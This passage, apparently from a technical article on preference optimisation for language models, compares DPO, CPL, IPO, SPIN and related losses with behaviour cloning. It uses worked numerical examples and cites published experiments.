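They also tested the token-level reading with beam search, which builds several probable responses in parallel and keeps the best. An ideal search would maximise the reward so far, including the penalty for leaving the reference, plus the value of the state reached. By the telescoping argument, this is the same as maximising log π* over the tokens so far, so plain beam search on a DPO model should find better responses. With five beams, the model's win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries rose by 10 to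 15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. The improvement fits the theory, but beam search also helps many models without preference training, so it isn't strong evidence that the log-ratios are advantages.

### Where reward and regret part

If people compare responses that haven't ended, V*(s_T) no longer disappears. Suppose they see only the first word of each Great Wall answer. Neither word has earned any reward yet, so the reward view predicts that they choose "no" half the time, while the regret view predicts that they choose it 90% of the time. One can calculate the same loss in both cases, but if people did choose each word half the time, training on those choices would make "no" and "yes" equally probable.

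Kim and colleagues make this point in general terms. A reward is known only up to a function of the state, and that function cancels in a one-step problem but not between partial responses. Methods that maximise reward then have to fix it by a convention, such as normalising the rewards, whereas regret doesn't depend on it.

They also added unfinished responses to DPO's training data by taking correct solutions to mathematics problems, deleting the last 16 to 80 tokens, including the answer, and labelling the complete version as preferred. With up to 30,000 such pairs, the accuracy of a DPO-trained model with 1.7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems rose from 72.6% to 77.7%. With their own regret-based method, accuracy barely changed, from 80.5% to 80.3%. They conclude that regret already includes the preference for finished work that DPO has to learn from data.

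DPO's gain may have a simpler explanation. The truncated solution is the beginning of the complete one, so the shared tokens cancel in the margin and only the deleted ones remain. Unless the software adds an end marker to the truncated version, the pair contains no rejected action, so training on it only raises the probability of a correct ending, which is close to behaviour cloning. Plain CPL would have particular trouble with such pairs, because every extra token lowers a response's score. In the Great Wall example, it predicts that 60% of the time people prefer an unfinished "no" to the same "no" with its explanation.

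**Different starting states.** Suppose another prompt has two possible answers, with rewards of 1.10 and 0. The prompt's value is log 4, or 1.39, so the better answer has an advantage of −0.29. The explained "no" about the Great Wall has a higher reward, 1.79, but a lower advantage, −0.51. If people compare these two answers, the reward view predicts that they choose the Great Wall answer 67% of the time, and the regret view predicts 44%. The DPO loss on this pair would be right if people choose by regret but wrong if they choose by reward.

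When the discount factor γ is below 1, the discounted advantages of a complete response still telescope to its discounted reward minus the value of the prompt, so reward and regret still agree. The losses differ, however, because DPO weights every token's log-ratio equally, while CPL gives later tokens less weight. With γ = 0.99, the last token of a 300-token response counts 5% as much as the first. This weighting would be a poor choice for a mathematics problem in which the answer comes at the end.

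**Random transitions.** When the next state is partly a matter of chance, the advantage contains its average value, but what follows depends on the state that actually occurs. For a complete segment with γ = 1, the total reward is

V*(s_0) + Σ A*(s_t,a_t) + Σ (V*(s_{t+1}) − E[V*(s_{t+1})])

The last sum is the effect of randomness in the environment. It is zero for a single chatbot response, but not for a conversation with a user or for a model that browses the web.

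Suppose a model asks a user a clarifying question. Half the time the reply is useful and the conversation earns a total reward of 2, and otherwise it earns 0. The model handles either reply equally well. People who choose by total reward prefer the conversation with the useful reply 88% of the time, while people who choose by regret prefer it half the time.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest in *From r to Q* that DPO on complete trajectories could teach conversational agents to explore optimally. The loss is easy to calculate because the user's replies have the same probability under the policy and the reference, so those terms cancel. However, the derivation assumes deterministic transitions, and a user's reply can vary. If people judge trajectories by their outcomes, training will tend to raise the probability of whatever the model wrote after a useful reply from the user and lower that of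 whatever it wrote after a useless one, even if both were the best responses it could have written.

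## When training on preferred actions becomes behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning on preferred actions minimises −log π(a+|s) and ignores a−. Comparing it with DPO and CPL raises two separate questions. The first is when a contrastive loss equals the cloning loss. The second is when the preferred actions are samples from π*, so that a perfect clone of them is the regularised optimal policy. The first condition can hold without the second. For example, CLIC's loss becomes a cloning loss when its ball shrinks to a point, but the clone then copies the teacher's corrections whether or not they are optimal.

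The table lists six situations in which a contrastive loss comes close to cloning.

| Situation | Contrastive loss compared with cloning | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Two possible actions, temperature 1, no reference or a uniform one | the same loss | exact |
| One choice from all the actions, temperature 1 | the same loss | exact |
| Many rejected samples from π_ref, β = 1 | the same gradient | limiting |
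| Rejected-segment weight λ = 0 | cloning with unequal weights | approximate |
| Rejected responses sampled from the current policy, which is also π_ref | β/2 times the cloning gradient | exact on average, but only for the first step |
| π_ref is an ideal preferred policy | an upper bound, plus an added cloning term | approximate |

### Two possible actions

Suppose a state has only two possible actions. With α = 1 and no reference policy, the CPL loss is

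−log[π(a+|s)/(π(a+|s) + π(a−|s))] = −log π(a+|s)

because the two probabilities add up to 1. This is the cloning loss. DPO with β = 1 and a uniform reference gives the same result.

The preferred actions are also samples from π*. People choose an action with probability π*(a|s) divided by the sum of π* over the two actions. That sum is 1, so they choose each action with probability π*(a|s). For example, if the rewards are 1.10 and 0, π* is (0.75, 0.25) and people choose the first action 75% of the time. Cloning their choices therefore recovers π*.

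Neither result holds at other temperatures. People's choices depend on the reward gap, not on the α a researcher picks for training, so a clone always gives the first action a probability of 0.75, which is optimal only when α = 1. Training with the contrastive loss converges to the optimal policy for the chosen α, which gives that action a probability of 0.9 when α = 0.5 and 0.63 when α = 2.

They also fail when the reference policy isn't uniform. In the earlier example, where the reference gave the better response a probability of 0.1, a policy cloned from people's choices gives that response 0.73, while DPO with β = 1 gives it 0.23. The cloned policy scores −0.40 on reward minus KL penalty, compared with 0.16 for DPO's policy. Someone who distrusts the reference might still prefer the cloned policy.

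### One choice from every action

With more than two actions, the results still hold if people choose from all of them at once. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the probability that they choose action a is

exp(A*(s,a)) / Σ exp(A*(s,a′)) = π*(a|s)

when α = 1, so each choice is a sample from π*. The matching contrastive loss divides π(a+|s) by the sum of π over all the actions. That sum is 1, which again leaves −log π(a+|s).

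Hejna and colleagues extend this to rankings by writing CPL's loss as a sum of InfoNCE terms, one for each position. Each term compares a segment's score with the scores of that segment and all segments ranked below it.

If a ranking covers every action in a state and α = 1, the first term is the cloning loss for the top action. The second is

−log[π(a₂|s)/(1 − π(a₁|s))]

which is the cloning loss for the second action once the first is no longer available. The ranking loss therefore treats a ranking as a series of draws from the policy without replacement. Under π* in the Great Wall example, the correct ranking has a probability of 0.6 × (0.3/0.4) × 1 = 0.45, so its loss is 0.80. With enough data, cloning only the top choices would give the same policy, but the lower positions supply extra information about it.

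For segments, the first term equals the cloning loss only if people choose from every possible segment that starts in the same state, the outcome of every action is certain, and γ = 1. The sum that CPL divides by is then 1, because it adds up the probabilities of all the action sequences. With discounting or random outcomes, the sum is no longer 1.

Someone who writes an answer from scratch has, in a sense, chosen once from all possible answers to the prompt. *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* (2024) describes supervised fine-tuning on such answers as cloning an expert's policy. If experts choose each answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, their policy is π* at temperature 1. This assumption is generous, because people who write training data might never think of the best answer.

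### Pairs from a larger set

Most comparisons are between two actions out of many, and then neither result holds in general. With α = 1 and no reference, the two losses are related by

−log π(a+|s) = −log[π(a+|s)/(π(a+|s) + π(a−|s))] − log(π(a+|s) + π(a−|s))

The first term on the right is the contrastive loss. The second falls as the policy puts more probability on the two actions that people saw, including the one they rejected. Cloning minimises both terms, so its result depends on which pairs people compare.

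In the Great Wall example, suppose people see each of the three possible pairs equally often. They choose action 1 over action 2 two times in three and over action 3 six times in seven. Its share of all the preferred actions is therefore

(2/3 + 6/7)/3 = 0.508

Action 2 wins a third of its comparisons with action 1 and three quarters of those with action 3, so its share of all wins is 0.361. Action 3 makes up the remaining 0.131. A perfect clone copies these shares. The contrastive loss recovers π* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) from the same data because it fits how often each action beats each of the others, rather than how often it wins overall.

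| Temperature | Policy from the contrastive loss | Policy from cloning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.999, 0.001, 0.000) | (0.508, 0.361, 0.131) |
| 0.5 | (0.783, 0.196, 0.022) | (0.508, 0.361, 0.131) |
| 1 | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) | (0.508, 0.361, 0.131) |
| 2 | (0.473, 0.334, 0.193) | (0.508, 0.361, 0.131) |

The clone isn't the optimal policy at any temperature, because its probability ratio of action 1 to action 2 matches a temperature of about 2.0, while its ratio of action 2 to action 3 matches one of about 1.1.

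The clone's behaviour depends on how often each pair is compared. If 80% of the comparisons are between the bare "no" and the "yes", and each of the other two pairs makes up 10%, the preferred actions are distributed as (0.152, 0.633, 0.214). A clone then gives the bare "no" 63% of the time, mainly because it appeared in so many comparisons. The contrastive loss still recovers π*, since all three pairs appear in the data.

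There is also a limit on how far cloning can improve on the policy that produced the pairs. Suppose both answers come from the reference policy, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend for DPO. The share of preferred answers that are a is

2 π_ref(a|s) × (probability that a beats another answer sampled from π_ref)

which is at most 2π_ref(a|s). Cloning the preferred answers can therefore at most double the probability of any answer. With the reference (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the preferred answers split (0.291, 0.355, 0.354), so cloning reduces wrong answers from 50% to 35%. DPO with β = 1 reduces them to 19%, and with β = 0.1 it gives the explained "no" more than 99.8% of the time.

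Some mixes of pairs make cloning recover π* exactly. Suppose one action in each pair is sampled from π*, the other is chosen uniformly from the remaining N − 1 actions, and people see the two in random order. The pair of actions i and j then appears with probability (π*_i + π*_j)/(N − 1), and people choose i from it with probability π*_i/(π*_i + π*_j). The product, π*_i/(N − 1), is the probability that i is paired with j and chosen. Summing over the N − 1 other actions gives π*_i. In the Great Wall example, this means showing actions 1 and 2 in 45% of comparisons, 1 and 3 in 35%, and 2 and 3 in 20%. This method is impractical because it requires samples from the policy that training is supposed to find, but it suggests that cloning is more accurate when one of the two options is already good.

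*On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) concludes that RLHF and DPO essentially imitate the distribution of chosen responses, with the KL divergence reversed. RLHF does imitate π* in the sense that it minimises KL(π‖π*), whereas cloning minimises the divergence in the other direction. But the distribution of chosen responses is π* only under special conditions such as those above. With the three equally common Great Wall pairs, imitating the chosen answers would give (0.508, 0.361, 0.131), but DPO with a uniform reference and β = 1 gives a different distribution.

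### Many rejected samples

People can't choose from every possible response, but a program can approximate the sum over all of them by sampling. Suppose each preferred action comes with K rejected ones sampled from π_ref. With β = 1, write the ratio π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) as ρ(a). The contrastive loss is

−log[ρ(a+) / (ρ(a+) + ρ(a₁) + … + ρ(a_K))]

The average of ρ over samples from the reference policy is

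Σ π_ref(a|s) × π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) = Σ π(a|s) = 1

With many samples, the sum in the denominator is therefore close to K, and the loss is approximately

−log π(a+|s) + log π_ref(a+|s) + log K

Only the first term depends on the policy, so the gradient approaches the cloning gradient as K grows. A plain CPL loss with α = 1 and rejected actions sampled uniformly has the same limit.

The number of samples needed depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference. In the Great Wall example, with policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and reference (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the ratios are 3, 1 and 0.2. Weighted by the reference probabilities, their average is 1 and their standard deviation is about 1.06, so the average over 100 samples will typically be within about 0.1 of 1. For long chatbot responses, the ratios can vary by many orders of magnitude, and a few rare samples may dominate the sum.

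The limit also depends on β being 1. At other values, the average becomes Σ π_ref(a|s)^(1−β) π(a|s)^β, which changes with the policy, so its gradient doesn't disappear. Even at β = 1, the result shows only that the loss reduces to behaviour cloning. The trained policy copies whatever distribution the preferred actions came from, which may be very different from π*.

### Removing the rejected segment's score

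CPL's variant for limited data multiplies the rejected segment's score by λ. Hejna and colleagues define it only for λ strictly between 0 and 1, but one can ask what happens as λ approaches 0. For a single action the loss becomes

−log σ(α log π(a+|s)) = log(1 + π(a+|s)^(−α))

The rejected action has disappeared. A training step raises log π(a+|s) with strength

α / (1 + π(a+|s)^α)

which is α when the action's probability is close to 0 and α/2 when it is close to 1. Cloning uses the same strength for every example. Setting λ = 0 therefore gives cloning with up to twice as much weight on improbable actions as on probable ones.

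The unequal weights shift the optimum. Suppose there are two actions, α = 1, and the preferred actions are split 80/20. A clone gives the first action a probability of 0.80. If x is that probability under the λ = 0 loss, the upward and downward pushes balance when

0.8/(x(1 + x)) = 0.2/((1 − x)(2 − x))

This simplifies to 3x² − 13x + 8 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is x = 0.743. The policy gives the rarer action a probability of about 26% instead of 20%, because examples of it get more weight.

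The distortion is smaller at low temperatures. With α = 0.1, both actions have a weight close to α/2, and the optimum is about 0.79. The distortion is also small for long segments, whose total probability is nearly always close to 0. With α = γ = 1, a 64-step segment whose actions each have a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of 0.001 and a weight of 99.9% of α. When γ is below 1, the loss also gives later actions less weight, which ordinary cloning doesn't do.

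Training can depart further from cloning for robots with continuous actions. Their policies assign probability densities, which can exceed 1, so the weight can fall below α/2 and approach 0. A segment that the policy already imitates very precisely then has almost no effect on training.

### Self-play fine-tuning

A language model can supply the rejected responses itself. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes SPIN, a method that needs only an ordinary fine-tuning dataset of prompts and good answers. The current model generates an answer to each prompt, which is treated as rejected, and the dataset's answer is treated as preferred, without anyone comparing the two. SPIN then trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, using the current model as the reference. The trained model generates the rejected answers for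 the next round.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a game in which the new model learns to distinguish the dataset's answers from the previous model's. They also allow other loss functions, and choosing the logistic one gives the DPO loss.

**The first step.** At the start of a round, π = π_ref, so every pair has a weight of 1/2 and its gradient is

−(β/2) [∇log π(a+|s) − ∇log π(a−|s)]

The rejected answer is a sample from π, and the average of the last term over such samples is

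Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. On average, only the preferred answer's term is left, so the expected gradient is β/2 times the cloning gradient.

Suppose three answers about the Great Wall have probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) in the dataset and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) under the model. If each answer has its own logit, a cloning step changes the logits in proportion to (0.4, 0, −0.4). With β = 0.1, the average SPIN step is one twentieth as large, (0.02, 0, −0.02). The factor of β/2 may make little practical difference, since Chen and colleagues train with RMSProp, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, but the rejected samples do add noise.

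(DPO's usual pairs start in a similar way. If both answers come from the reference policy and people choose between them, the rejected answers aren't a fair sample of the policy, so their gradients don't average to zero. But the preferred and rejected answers together are a fair sample, which means that the two average gradients are equal and opposite. The first step is then β times the cloning gradient on the preferred answers.)

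After the first step, the rejected answers no longer cancel. They came from the old policy, so lowering their average log-probability increases KL(π_ref‖π). The SPIN loss therefore rewards both imitating the dataset and moving away from the old policy. A linear loss would reward both without limit, and Chen and colleagues chose the logistic loss partly to prevent that.

They prove that training can stop at a fixed point, where the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. The preferred and rejected answers are then samples from one distribution, so the average margin is 0 for any policy. Because −log σ is convex, the average loss is at least the loss at a margin of 0, which is log 2. The current model already has a loss of log 2 on every pair, so no policy can improve on it. They also prove that if the distributions differ, there is some β for which the current model isn't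 optimal. When every answer has its own logit, the first-step calculation shows that this holds for every β above 0, because the cloning gradient isn't zero.

SPIN therefore has the same target as behaviour cloning, a policy that reproduces the dataset. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well the model can perform.

**How a round changes the policy.** If p is the distribution of the dataset's answers, the policy that minimises the loss in a round satisfies

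π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) × (p(a|s)/π_old(a|s))^(1/β)

To see why, suppose you are given two answers, one from the dataset and one from the old model, but not told which is which. The log-odds that the first came from the dataset are the difference between the two values of log(p/π_old). The loss is lowest when β log(π_new/π_old) gives the same differences, and solving for π_new gives the formula.

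With β = 1, the formula gives π_new = p, so one round would produce a perfect clone. With other values, each round multiplies the error in the log-odds between any two answers by 1 − 1/β. This implies convergence to the dataset's distribution only when β is above 1/2, although Chen and colleagues write that the process naturally converges to it. They use β = 0.1, where the multiplier is −9.

Suppose the dataset is split 60/40 between two answers and the model starts at 50/50. With β = 0.1, minimising the loss completely would take the first answer's probability to 0.98 after one round and to about 10⁻¹⁴ after two. The experiments showed no such swing. Training for two epochs per round at a low learning rate presumably stops far short of the minimum, so early stopping seems to help keep training stable in a way the theory doesn't explain. In the last round, Chen and colleagues raise β to 5,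 where minimising the loss would remove only a fifth of the remaining error.

The SPIN experiments started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat200k, a dataset of 200,000 dialogues. SPIN used 50,000 prompts from that dataset. The table gives the average score on the six benchmarks of the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, which test reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness.

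| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 |
| One more epoch of supervised fine-tuning | 57.23 |
| SPIN, first round | 60.80 |
| SPIN, second round | 62.12 |
| SPIN, third round | 62.97 |
| SPIN, fourth round | 63.16 |
| DPO on about 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4 | 61.31 |
| SPIN, four rounds, then DPO | 64.05 |

Much of the gain came from school mathematics problems, where the score rose from 26.8 to 39.0, and from truthfulness, where it rose from 43.7 to 54.9. The general knowledge score fell by about a point. Training longer in the first round didn't raise the score as high as a second round did, so generating new answers seems to matter.

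SPIN's first step is, on average, in the same direction as a cloning step, yet further cloning lowered the score. SPIN's improvement therefore probably comes from later steps, when the model's own answers serve as negative examples, though differences in training settings could also contribute. If the starting model had fully converged on the dataset, the cloning gradient, and hence SPIN's average first step, would have been zero.

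OpenAI's models produced the UltraChat dialogues that SPIN used as target answers, although Chen and colleagues describe those answers as human. SPIN was helping a small model imitate a more capable one, so the results also aren't quite a case of a model improving without a stronger teacher.

### An ideal policy as the reference

In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) combine a contrastive loss with behaviour cloning for machine translation. Yang and colleagues' constrained preference optimisation is a different method with the same initials, CPO. For each sentence, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues collect one human translation and two from language models, then use automatic scorers to choose the best as the preferred translation and the worst as the rejected one.

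They want to avoid the cost of DPO's reference model, which doubles the memory needed for the models and requires running two of them on every example. They therefore use a uniform reference, which turns the loss into plain CPL with each translation as a single action. To justify the change, Xu and colleagues consider DPO with an unusual reference policy, π_w, which matches the distribution of the preferred translations exactly. They prove that

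DPO loss with reference π_w + C ≤ loss with a uniform reference

where C doesn't depend on the policy in training. Lowering the right-hand side therefore lowers a ceiling on the DPO loss.

The theorem is less informative than it sounds, because a bound of this form holds for any reference policy. Let x = (π(a−|s)/π(a+|s))^β, and let R = (π_ref(a+|s)/π_ref(a−|s))^β. The DPO loss on the pair is log(1 + xR), and the loss with a uniform reference is log(1 + x). If R is at most 1, the DPO loss is the smaller of the two. If R is greater than 1, then

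log(1 + xR) ≤ log(R + xR) = log R + log(1 + x)

In both cases, the DPO loss exceeds the other loss by at most a constant that depends only on the reference policy. The argument holds even if that policy is not ideal.

An upper bound can also be minimised by a different policy from the loss it bounds. In the Great Wall example with β = 1, suppose π_w is the optimal policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Minimising the loss with a uniform reference gives π_w. DPO with π_w as the reference shifts the policy further towards the preferred actions and converges to (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). The bound is also loose: for actions 1 and 3, at the policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the DPO loss is 0.69 and the bound is 1.95.

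In this case, missing the minimum of the DPO loss helps, since π_w was supposed to be the target. But then the uniform reference works because of the CPL derivation, in which people choose by advantage, rather than because it resembles DPO.

Xu and colleagues also want to keep the policy close to the preferred translations, so they add a constraint that KL(π_w‖π) must be small. In practice this becomes an extra cloning term, and the full loss on a pair is

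−log σ(β log π(a+|s) − β log π(a−|s)) − log π(a+|s)

They take the idea from a variant of CPL in which Hejna and colleagues add a cloning term to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

With β = 0.1, which Xu and colleagues use, this loss is mostly cloning. The cloning term raises log π(a+|s) with a gradient weight of 1. The contrastive term adds at most 0.1 to that weight, and lowers log π(a−|s) with a weight of at most 0.1. Over a training run, though, even this small push away from slightly flawed translations could add up.

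### When cloning the preferred responses changes nothing

In SPIN, the preferred responses come from outside the model and the rejected ones from the reference policy. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite arrangement, where the preferred responses are sampled from the reference policy and the rejected ones from another policy, π_l. This reasonably describes DPO when researchers first fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses, and it means that cloning those responses further would achieve nothing.

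DPO can still learn from such pairs. The reasoning behind SPIN's update formula also applies here, with the preferred responses' distribution in place of p and the rejected responses' distribution below it in the ratio. The DPO loss is lowest when

π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) × (π_ref(a|s)/π_l(a|s))^(1/β)

so DPO raises the probability of responses that the reference policy gives more often than π_l does. Setting π equal to a target policy π* and solving for π_l gives

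π_l(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) × (π_ref(a|s)/π*(a|s))^β

Won and colleagues derive this as the ideal distribution for rejected responses. If the rejected responses follow it, DPO recovers the target.

Won and colleagues explain the result using the differential information distribution, which is π*/π_ref normalised to sum to 1. It gives high probability to the responses that must become more common. In the Great Wall example, moving from the reference (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to the target (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) triples the first probability, leaves the second unchanged and divides the third by five. The ratios 3, 1 and 0.2 normalise to (0.714, 0.238, 0.048). DPO recovers the target if people's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model whose score is β times the logarithm of this distribution. They prove that β log(π/π_ref) is the only score, up to an additive constant, that recovers the target from such data.

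For these two policies and β = 1, the ideal distribution of rejected responses is (0.023, 0.105, 0.872), so 87% of them are the wrong answer. With β = 0.1, the distribution is (0.168, 0.281, 0.551), which is only slightly worse than the reference. Researchers disagree about whether rejected responses should be much worse than the preferred ones or nearly as good. According to this formula, how much worse they should be depends on β and on how far the target is from the reference.

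The three losses produce three different policies from the same pairs when β = α = 1:

| Loss | Resulting policy |
|---|---|
| DPO | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) |
| CPL without a reference | (0.714, 0.238, 0.048) |
| Behaviour cloning on preferred answers | (0.200, 0.300, 0.500) |

CPL learns the differential information distribution because it has no reference policy to multiply that distribution by. DPO's advantage here comes from data built around its own reference policy, so it doesn't make CPL a worse method.

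Won and colleagues tested the result on a small synthetic problem. They gave each option in the reference policy a random logit, divided the logits by a constant to make the target policy, and sampled rejected options from the ideal distribution. A policy trained without a reference converged to the differential information distribution, and one trained with DPO converged to the target. Policies trained with four other preference losses ended up further from the target. The experiment confirms the algebra, but its data were constructed to satisfy the condition.

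The formula is hard to use in practice because sampling from the ideal distribution requires the target policy. A real dataset may still satisfy the condition approximately. Won and colleagues argue that it does whenever the target separates preferred from rejected responses more clearly than the reference does, and the reference more clearly than π_l. Some value of β will then fit any single pair, but the same β has to fit every pair in the dataset, which looks like a much stronger requirement. They report that the preferences in real instruction-following datasets look more like differential information than like direct samples of a target policy. If so, cloning the preferred responses would miss much of what the comparisons contain.

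## What preference pairs leave undetermined

Preference pairs contain information that cloning ignores, but they can leave open how much probability a policy gives to actions outside the data, which cloning determines. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions. People compare the first two actions, choosing each half the time, and never compare the third. The contrastive loss is lowest when the first two actions are equally probable, so the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both minimise it. The second policy takes the third action 80% of the time, even though that action never appears in the data.

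Behaviour cloning on the preferred actions has only one solution here, (0.5, 0.5, 0). Its loss is 0.69 for that policy and 2.30 for (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), because any probability on the third action leaves less for the two that people chose. A perfect clone would therefore never try the third action, even though it might be the best of the three.

### Directions in which the loss is flat

To show how general the problem is, Hejna and colleagues rewrite the CPL loss as logistic regression. Treat log π as a long list of numbers, one for each combination of state and action. For each comparison, make a list x of the same length. It contains γ^t wherever the preferred segment takes that action in that state at step t, −γ^t wherever the rejected segment does, and 0 everywhere else. The loss on the comparison is then

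−log σ(α x·log π)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Stack the lists for all comparisons as the rows of a matrix X. Any change u to log π for which Xu = 0 leaves every margin, and so the loss, as it was. The set of such changes is called the null space of X.

In the three-action example, every row is (1, −1, 0) or (−1, 1, 0). Subtracting 1.39 from the first two log-probabilities of the policy (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and adding 1.39 to the third gives (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), and the margin is still 0. The probabilities still add up to 1 because the third action gains what the other two lose. The general construction in the paper also relies on an action outside the data to absorb the difference. If people compared every action in the state, at least through a chain of other comparisons, the only way to change the log-probabilities without changing the margins would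 be to add the same nonzero constant to all of them, and the probabilities would then no longer add up to 1.

Real datasets have far too few comparisons to determine a separate number for each state-action pair. One of the robot datasets has 20,000 segments of 64 steps and 10,000 comparisons. If no state occurs twice, the comparison matrix has 1.28 million columns, one per recorded state-action pair, and 10,000 rows, one per comparison, so its null space has at least 1.27 million dimensions. A neural network can't adjust all those numbers independently, which removes some of the freedom. How it treats actions that nobody compared then depends on its architecture, initialisation and optimiser.

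### Labels without noise

A second problem arises even when people compare every action. If they all agree, the DPO margin grows without limit, and *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty then stops working. Suppose there are two actions, the reference policy is (0.5, 0.5), and everyone prefers the first action. The Bradley–Terry model can produce unanimous choices only if the reward gap is infinite. The optimal odds are the reference odds multiplied by exp(gap/β), so they are also infinite. The optimal policy is therefore (1, 0) whatever β is, even if a researcher sets β = 1,000 to keep the policy close to the reference.

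The labels for a pair can be unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one response, three independent labels will all agree 52% of the time. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so their labels can't show disagreement about a pair. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less from this because researchers regularise the reward model, which keeps the rewards finite and lets the KL penalty in the second stage still constrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection.

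Their alternative is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one from the policy that produced the data, minus the usual KL penalty. A probability can't exceed 1, so it can't outweigh the penalty without limit. In terms of DPO's margin m, the loss on a pair is proportional to

(m − ½)²

The log-odds therefore move away from the reference by 1/(2β) when labels are unanimous. In the two-action example, the first action has probability 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1, and its probability approaches 0.5 as β grows.

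Azar and colleagues tested this with three actions and one label for each pair, which ranked a above b and b above c. DPO converged to always choosing a at every β they tried, but IPO did not when β was large. With a uniform reference and β = 1, IPO's optimum gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. In another experiment, c never won a comparison, and DPO reduced its probability to zero. The dataset printed in the paper has two conflicting comparisons of a and b and none involving c. Neither loss would change c's logit on that data, so the real dataset presumably included a comparison that c lost.

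*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats DPO as a classifier trained on labels that are 100% certain. Conservative DPO keeps the DPO loss but treats each label as wrong with some fixed probability ε, which makes the target finite, as the squared loss does. IPO's target of ½ is the margin at which DPO would settle if 62% of people chose a+.

### When the preferred action is always the best one

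One might expect noiseless labels to make contrastive training equivalent to cloning. Suppose a+ is always the best action in its state. A perfect clone then always takes the best action, which is the right result for anyone who wants a greedy policy. (At a positive temperature π* still takes other actions some of the time.)

The contrastive loss is still a different function from the cloning loss. Suppose everyone prefers action 1 to action 2, nobody compares action 3, and α = 1. A policy that gives the three actions probabilities of 0.05, 0.0005 and 0.9495 has a contrastive loss of 0.01 and a cloning loss of 3.00. If people compare action 1 with *every* other action and always prefer it, both losses approach their minimum only as its probability approaches 1. They then lead to the same policy in the limit, but only the contrastive loss gives each example less weight as the policy approaches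 that limit. The two losses are equal only under a further condition, such as there being only two possible actions.

Continuous actions make the difference easier to see. In their main robot experiments, Hejna and colleagues use policies with a centre c and a fixed spread, so they compute log π(a|s) as −‖c − a‖². Take the earlier correction from a− = (0, 0) to a+ = (3, 4), and suppose both actions start from the same state. The CPL margin is

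α(‖c‖² − ‖c − a+‖²) = α(6c₁ + 8c₂ − 25)

Behaviour cloning puts the centre at (3, 4). The CPL margin is 25α there and 475α at (30, 40), and keeps growing as the centre moves further in the same direction. With only this pair, the optimal policy would make the robot reach as far as possible in the direction of the correction. In practice, the weight σ(−m) soon becomes tiny, and training on other comparisons moves the centre back.

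### Why both probabilities can fall

The DPO loss also leaves open the preferred response's own probability. *From r to Q* gave one reason to expect this probability to fall during training. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures it in GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, trained on 100 pairs of chatbot responses. The paper reports average log-probabilities of whole responses.

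| Epoch | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The typical preferred response became about 10²⁶ times less probable, while the loss improved throughout. A thousand epochs on 100 pairs is far more training than normal, but the decline was well under way by epoch 100.

Asadi and colleagues explain the fall by counting equations. Suppose a fraction ε of people choose a−. At the minimum of the loss,

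π(a+|s)/π(a−|s) = ((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/β) × π_ref(a+|s)/π_ref(a−|s)

This is one equation for two unknown probabilities. In the paper's example, β = 1, ε = 1/11 and the reference probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, so the ratio of the two probabilities must be 20. The pair (0.4, 0.02) satisfies this with both probabilities higher than under the reference, and (0.001, 0.00005) satisfies it with both lower. (The paper prints the last number as 0.0002, which would make the ratio 5.) The probabilities can rise only until they sum to 1, but they can fall towards zero.

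This shows that both probabilities can fall, but not why they do. If each response had its own logit, a small training step on one pair would change log π(a+|s) in proportion to 1 − π(a+|s) + π(a−|s). This is always positive, so the preferred response would gain probability at every step. The fall must therefore come from the neural network sharing parameters between responses, or from conflicts between pairs.

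Suppose people prefer the explained "no" about the Great Wall to the bare "no", and the reference policy gives the explained "no" a probability of 20%, the bare "no" 30%, and the wrong answer, "yes", 50%. Because the two "no" answers have much in common, the easiest change for the network might lower both their logits, by 1 for the explained "no" and by 2 for the bare "no". The odds of the explained "no" against the bare "no" would then improve from 2:3 to 1.8:1, as the label requires. But their probabilities would fall to 12% and 7%, and the probability of "yes" would rise to 81%.

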